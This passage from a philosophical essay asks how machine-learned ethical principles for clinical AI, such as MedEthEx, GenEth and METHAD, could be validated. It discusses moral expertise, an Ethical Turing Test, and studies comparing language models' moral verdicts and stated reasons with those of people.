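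Perception still has one advantage over intuition. The philosopher Brian Weatherson notes that perception divides into senses such as sight and touch, and that we can use each to calibrate the others. Irikefe objects that touch needs calibrating as much as sight does, but agreement between them is still some evidence that both are right, as it is when a surgeon finds what a scan showed. Weatherson finds it hard to see how intuitions could divide in this way. Huemer's distinction between formal and concrete intuitions is perhaps the nearest equivalent, but the formal ones are too abstract to check most verdicts about patients.

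### Checking part of the range

We rarely check an instrument over its whole range. In *Intuition & Calibration*, Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues suggest that checking some cases can be enough if we also have a theory of how the instrument works that explains why it should be reliable on the rest. They find no good way to do this for philosophical intuitions yet, but they think someone may find one.

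Irikefe thinks such a check is already possible for realistic examples. We are used to judging whether people are kind or cruel, and he argues that we use the same ability to judge a philosopher's example, provided that the events in it could easily happen. This would help the Andersons, since patients often refuse chemotherapy.

His best evidence, however, concerns knowledge rather than right and wrong. In one example, a man rings a hospital to ask about his wife and learns that a patient of that name is there. The patient is someone else, but his wife happens to be in another hospital. Researchers asked people in 23 countries whether he knows that his wife is in hospital, and between roughly 70 and 90 per cent agreed with most philosophers that he doesn't. So the answer doesn't depend much on culture. That doesn't show that the answer is correct, and agreement among experts doesn't show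 that a learned principle is correct either. The easy refusals are the part of the range that somebody is supposed to have checked, but the only check so far is that ethicists agree about them.

### How would anyone recognise a moral expert?

We could instead try to test how reliable the ethicists themselves are. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), the philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that we have no independent way to identify a moral expert. We can check a geographer's reliability by visiting a few of the places she describes, but a patient who wants to check an ethicist's has to judge for himself which of her past verdicts were right, and if he can do that, he hardly needs her.

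People readily defer to experts about geography but find it odd to defer to them about morality. McGrath presents this as a puzzle for realists, because if moral facts are as independent of us as rivers are, it is unclear why the two cases should differ. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the oddity by comparing moral deference to deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If ordinary people are ethicists' peers in this sense, the Andersons have less reason to take their training verdicts from ethicists alone.

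Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. For example, a hospital run by utilitarians might look for someone good at predicting consequences, while one run by followers of Ross might look for someone who notices when duties conflict. Each could find an excellent expert by its own standards, and the two experts might disagree about the religious patient.

### GenEth's Ethical Turing Test

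In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging whether a machine can think by testing whether a questioner can tell its answers from a person's. Anderson and Anderson adapted this into an Ethical Turing Test, which a system passes if its answers to ethical dilemmas match an ethicist's often enough.

Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about four kinds of dilemma: reminding patients to take medicine, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and a car that might take over from its driver. Their answers agreed with GenEth's principles in 123 of 140 cases, or 88 per cent. The project's own ethicist was one of the five and agreed every time. The other four disagreed on three, three, four and seven questions, so they agreed in 95 of 112 cases, or 85 per cent.

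About 60 per cent of the questions, which would be 17 of the 28, came from the training cases. GenEth's principles fit those cases by design, so on these questions the test mostly measures whether the four outside ethicists agree with whoever supplied the training verdicts. Only the other eleven questions, or 44 of the outsiders' 112 answers, test how well the principles generalise.

The Andersons report that a majority of the five agreed with the system on every question, and they take this to show a consensus. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, and none of these had more than two dissenters, since three would have been a majority. So six questions had two dissenters and five had one. Without the project's ethicist, the other four were evenly split on those six questions.

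The most contested dilemma was whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. This is awkward for the Andersons, who had chosen medical ethics for MedEthEx partly because they thought ethicists agree more in that field. They reply that hospitals are unlikely to leave such a sensitive decision to a machine, which may be true but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

They also expect that rewording the questions to emphasize the relevant features more would improve the result. It probably would, but it might make the test worse, because if the question mentions only harm, benefit and autonomy, an ethicist has no chance to object that the worker made the patient a promise.

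The test measures how well a principle reproduces the verdicts of some ethicists, most of whom did not train it. This matters because a principle that only its trainer accepted would be no use to a hospital. But the test does not show whether the principle tracks ethics or only the experts' habits.

### METHAD and the textbook answers

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) built METHAD, a program that covers more of medicine. As far as they knew, MedEthEx was the only earlier attempt at an algorithmic adviser on clinical ethics. METHAD advises on whether to go ahead with a treatment, using the same three principles of beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy. It leaves out justice because there is no agreed theory of how to share out medical resources.

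METHAD is a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a small network in which every unit stands for something its designers chose, such as the patient's ability to consent. It has 21 units and 54 connections. A user enters 20 facts about the case. Each unit adds up the values that reach it, weighted by connection strength, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and passes it on. This repeats until the values settle. The last unit's value is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly for it).

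A *genetic algorithm* sets the connection strengths. It starts with random sets of strengths, keeps those that give the best answers on the training cases, combines them, makes occasional random changes and repeats the process.

The 69 cases came from casebooks and textbooks on medical ethics, which often suggested an answer. Where they didn't, ethicists on the team decided what a clinical ethics committee would most likely recommend. So some of METHAD's "correct" answers are predictions of other people's verdicts rather than verdicts about what to do. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that committees' decisions are not morally objective, and say they aim to replicate the advice such committees typically give.

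The researchers repeatedly trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, counting any output of 0.5 or more as a recommendation to treat. The table shows how often METHAD agreed with the ethicists and textbooks.

| Type of case | Cases | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
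| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Pregnancy, abortion and the beginning of life | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

Random guesses would agree about half the time, so 75 per cent is a modest success for a program with so few examples. The figure for mental health means very little because it is based on only three cases.

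The most revealing discrepancy between METHAD and the textbooks concerned competent patients who refuse a treatment that would help them greatly. Textbooks often use the example of Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions. METHAD's score for treating these patients against their will was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the textbook answer. Many of its other training cases paired a large gain in life expectancy and few side effects with a strong recommendation to treat, and METHAD extended this pattern to patients who had refused. In response, Meier and colleagues added more cases in which autonomy decides the matter, which reduced the discrepancy. These additions may partly explain the high agreement on refusals.

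This was a sensible repair to a program that is supposed to copy ethics committees. It is also much more plausible that METHAD was wrong than that the committees were, because forcing a transfusion on a competent adult is a serious wrong that a few dozen textbook cases may not bring out. But this is a moral judgement, and METHAD's accuracy figures can't support it, because they count every departure from the textbook answer as a mistake. A paternalist could say that METHAD had learned the real pattern in the committees' verdicts, and that their deference to religious refusals was the anomaly. Rawls thought a principle should sometimes overrule a considered judgement, and to the people who made the judgement, such a correction might look just like METHAD's error.

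### Language models and their reasons

*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues, tests language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, on 1,000 moral scenarios. It scores their reasoning against more than 23,000 criteria for what experts think good reasoning about the scenarios should include or avoid. Because it scores reasoning, the test can include dilemmas with more than one defensible verdict. But a model loses no marks for missing an important consideration that the experts also missed.

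*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) reports that Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. This gives readers the final say instead of the ethicist, but the study measured perceived expertise, and readers may have been responding to a reassuring tone.

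Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues compared verdicts and reasons separately in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (August 2026). They chose 500 short items from an existing collection of moral problems, and three people from a pool of five judged each one. The annotators shared a broadly Central European background, and the paper does not present them as a panel of ethicists. Three leading models released in 2025, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, matched the majority verdict on 88 or 89 per cent of the items.

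For some items, annotators and models also chose reasons from a list of ten derived from Ross's duties. The table shows the average overlap between two sets of reasons. Overlap is the number of reasons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| | Annotators with each other | The three leading models with each other | Annotators with all seven models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongdoing | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
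| Duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The annotators' reasons overlapped with the models' almost as much as with one another's, so these figures alone don't show much difference between people and machines. They differed more clearly in how they classified excuses. The annotators most often classified an excuse as irrelevant to the duty (38 per cent), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57 per cent).

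In one item, someone says she needn't pay cash at a toll booth because she stole the car. The annotators and models all rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators labeled it irrelevant, but all the models labeled it morally wrong. Suppose instead her excuse is that a friend lent her the car. That is just as irrelevant to the toll, but borrowing a car isn't wrong. A judge who rejected the first excuse only because stealing is wrong has no reason to reject the second. So two judges who agree on every test case can still disagree on a new one.

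Machidon and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Learned principles have an advantage here. GenEth's designers, for example, can trace each verdict to the clause that produced it and the training case behind that clause. They could show the clause to ethicists and ask whether it gives the right reason. An ethicist might agree that the worker should try again with the cancer patient, but object that the patient's self-deception is the reason, which the clause reflects only through a score for autonomy. This would test tracking better than counting matching verdicts, although it would still rely on the ethicists' judgment.

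### Ethicists from other traditions

A hospital could present cases in which patients refused treatment to ethicists trained in other traditions, such as Confucian or Islamic ethics. It would need to include some who haven't read Beauchamp and Childress. It should give the ethicists the patients' stories rather than MedEthEx's scores, because an ethicist from a tradition where families share medical decisions may want to know what the patient's wife thinks, and MedEthEx has no score for that.

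Suppose this second panel reached the same verdicts as the learned rule. The commonsense inference leaves 155 possible sets of verdicts on the eighteen kinds of refusal, so a match by chance would be unlikely, even though some sets are more likely than others. Intuitionists can explain the agreement by saying that both panels saw what was right, while sceptics can say that evolution gave both panels the same biases. Agreement that pain is bad would not help us choose between these explanations, but agreement about the fatal religious refusal would favour the intuitionists, because evolution explains it less easily.

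If the panels disagreed, they should hear each other's arguments before we draw a conclusion. Continued disagreement would favour sceptics, or constructivists like Street who expect people with different values to have different reasons. If the panels came to agree, defenders of reflective equilibrium would have the better explanation.

Someone has to decide which traditions to consult and who counts as an expert in them. A hospital would presumably leave out a tradition that treats wives as their husbands' property. It would be right to do so, but it would be using its own moral views to choose the people who are supposed to check those views.

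### Details that should not matter

The learned rule takes only three numbers as input, so irrelevant details can affect its advice only through the people who supply those numbers. To test the whole process, researchers could give two groups of health workers the same story about a patient who refuses surgery, except that he is a professor in one version and a cleaner in the other. If the workers score the professor's refusal as more autonomous, MedEthEx may give different advice about the two men.

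On almost any view, failing this test would count against the principle, or at least against how people apply it. Intuitionists and constructivists can agree that a man's job doesn't affect whether he understands his situation. Passing would remove one of the sceptic's objections but give little support for any view.

Choosing which details should make no difference requires a moral assumption. The moralists of 1800 who deferred to husbands would not have listed a patient's sex among those details, so their principle could have passed the test. Particularists would add that no such list holds in every case.

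### Evidence about patients

Background theories can provide a check if they have independent support, as Daniels required. Meier and colleagues mention that people who have never had a particular disability or illness often underestimate the quality of life of those who have. The Andersons' verdict on the man with the facial growth depends on a similar judgement about quality of life. If research showed that people in his position gain only a little from surgery, his benefit score would drop by one step, and the learned rule would recommend accepting his refusal instead of trying again to persuade him.

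Researchers could also follow up patients who refused treatment to see whether they came to regret it. If regret was much more common among patients whose refusals ethicists had scored as less than fully autonomous, the scores would seem to measure something real about patients. If there was no difference, the scores might only reflect the ethicists' sympathies.

Good results here would support defenders of reflective equilibrium. Bad results would give the sceptic little support, because ethicists can be mistaken about the facts but right about what matters, and they could rescore the cases.

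The follow-up study depends on the assumption that later regret is a sign of a bad decision. That is often reasonable, but a man who loses his faith may regret a refusal that was fully his own at the time. The quality-of-life evidence depends on the assumption that patients know better than onlookers how well their lives are going.

### Learning from a past generation

Researchers could also train a program on an earlier generation's verdicts and test whether the principle it learns matches later corrections. They might collect a thousand verdicts that doctors in the 1950s, when medicine was more paternalistic, gave about patients who refused treatment, and ask present-day ethicists which verdicts were mistaken.

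Suppose the ethicists reject 200 of the thousand verdicts, and the learned principle departs from the doctors' verdicts in 60 cases. If its departures were unrelated to the later corrections, we would expect about 12 of the 60 to be among the 200. If 40 of them were, the principle would have predicted corrections to the verdicts it was learned from. This test requires a program that can overrule some of its training verdicts, which MedEthEx cannot do.

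The researchers would also have to keep later ideas out of the training. If they gave the program a duty to respect autonomy that the doctors never mentioned, they would have supplied the correction themselves. A present-day language model would be a poor choice because its training data includes text written after the 1950s.

Success would suggest that the later view was already implicit in the doctors' judgements, as in Douglass's argument about slaveholders. Defenders of reflective equilibrium and constructivists of Street's kind would expect this. Intuitionists could also welcome it, since it would show that a principle can move away from its judges' views in what intuitionists regard as the right direction. Failure would support the view that learned principles only reproduce their judges' views. It would leave open whether there is more to get right in ethics, because moral progress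 may depend on arguments and experiences that were missing from the doctors' verdicts, including those of patients.

The experiment assumes that the later generation is right. Most people would grant this about slavery, but some doctors may think that respect for autonomy has gone too far.

A hospital could run the same experiment starting now by publishing the cases in which a learned principle disagrees with today's ethicists, so that someone could re-examine them in fifty years.
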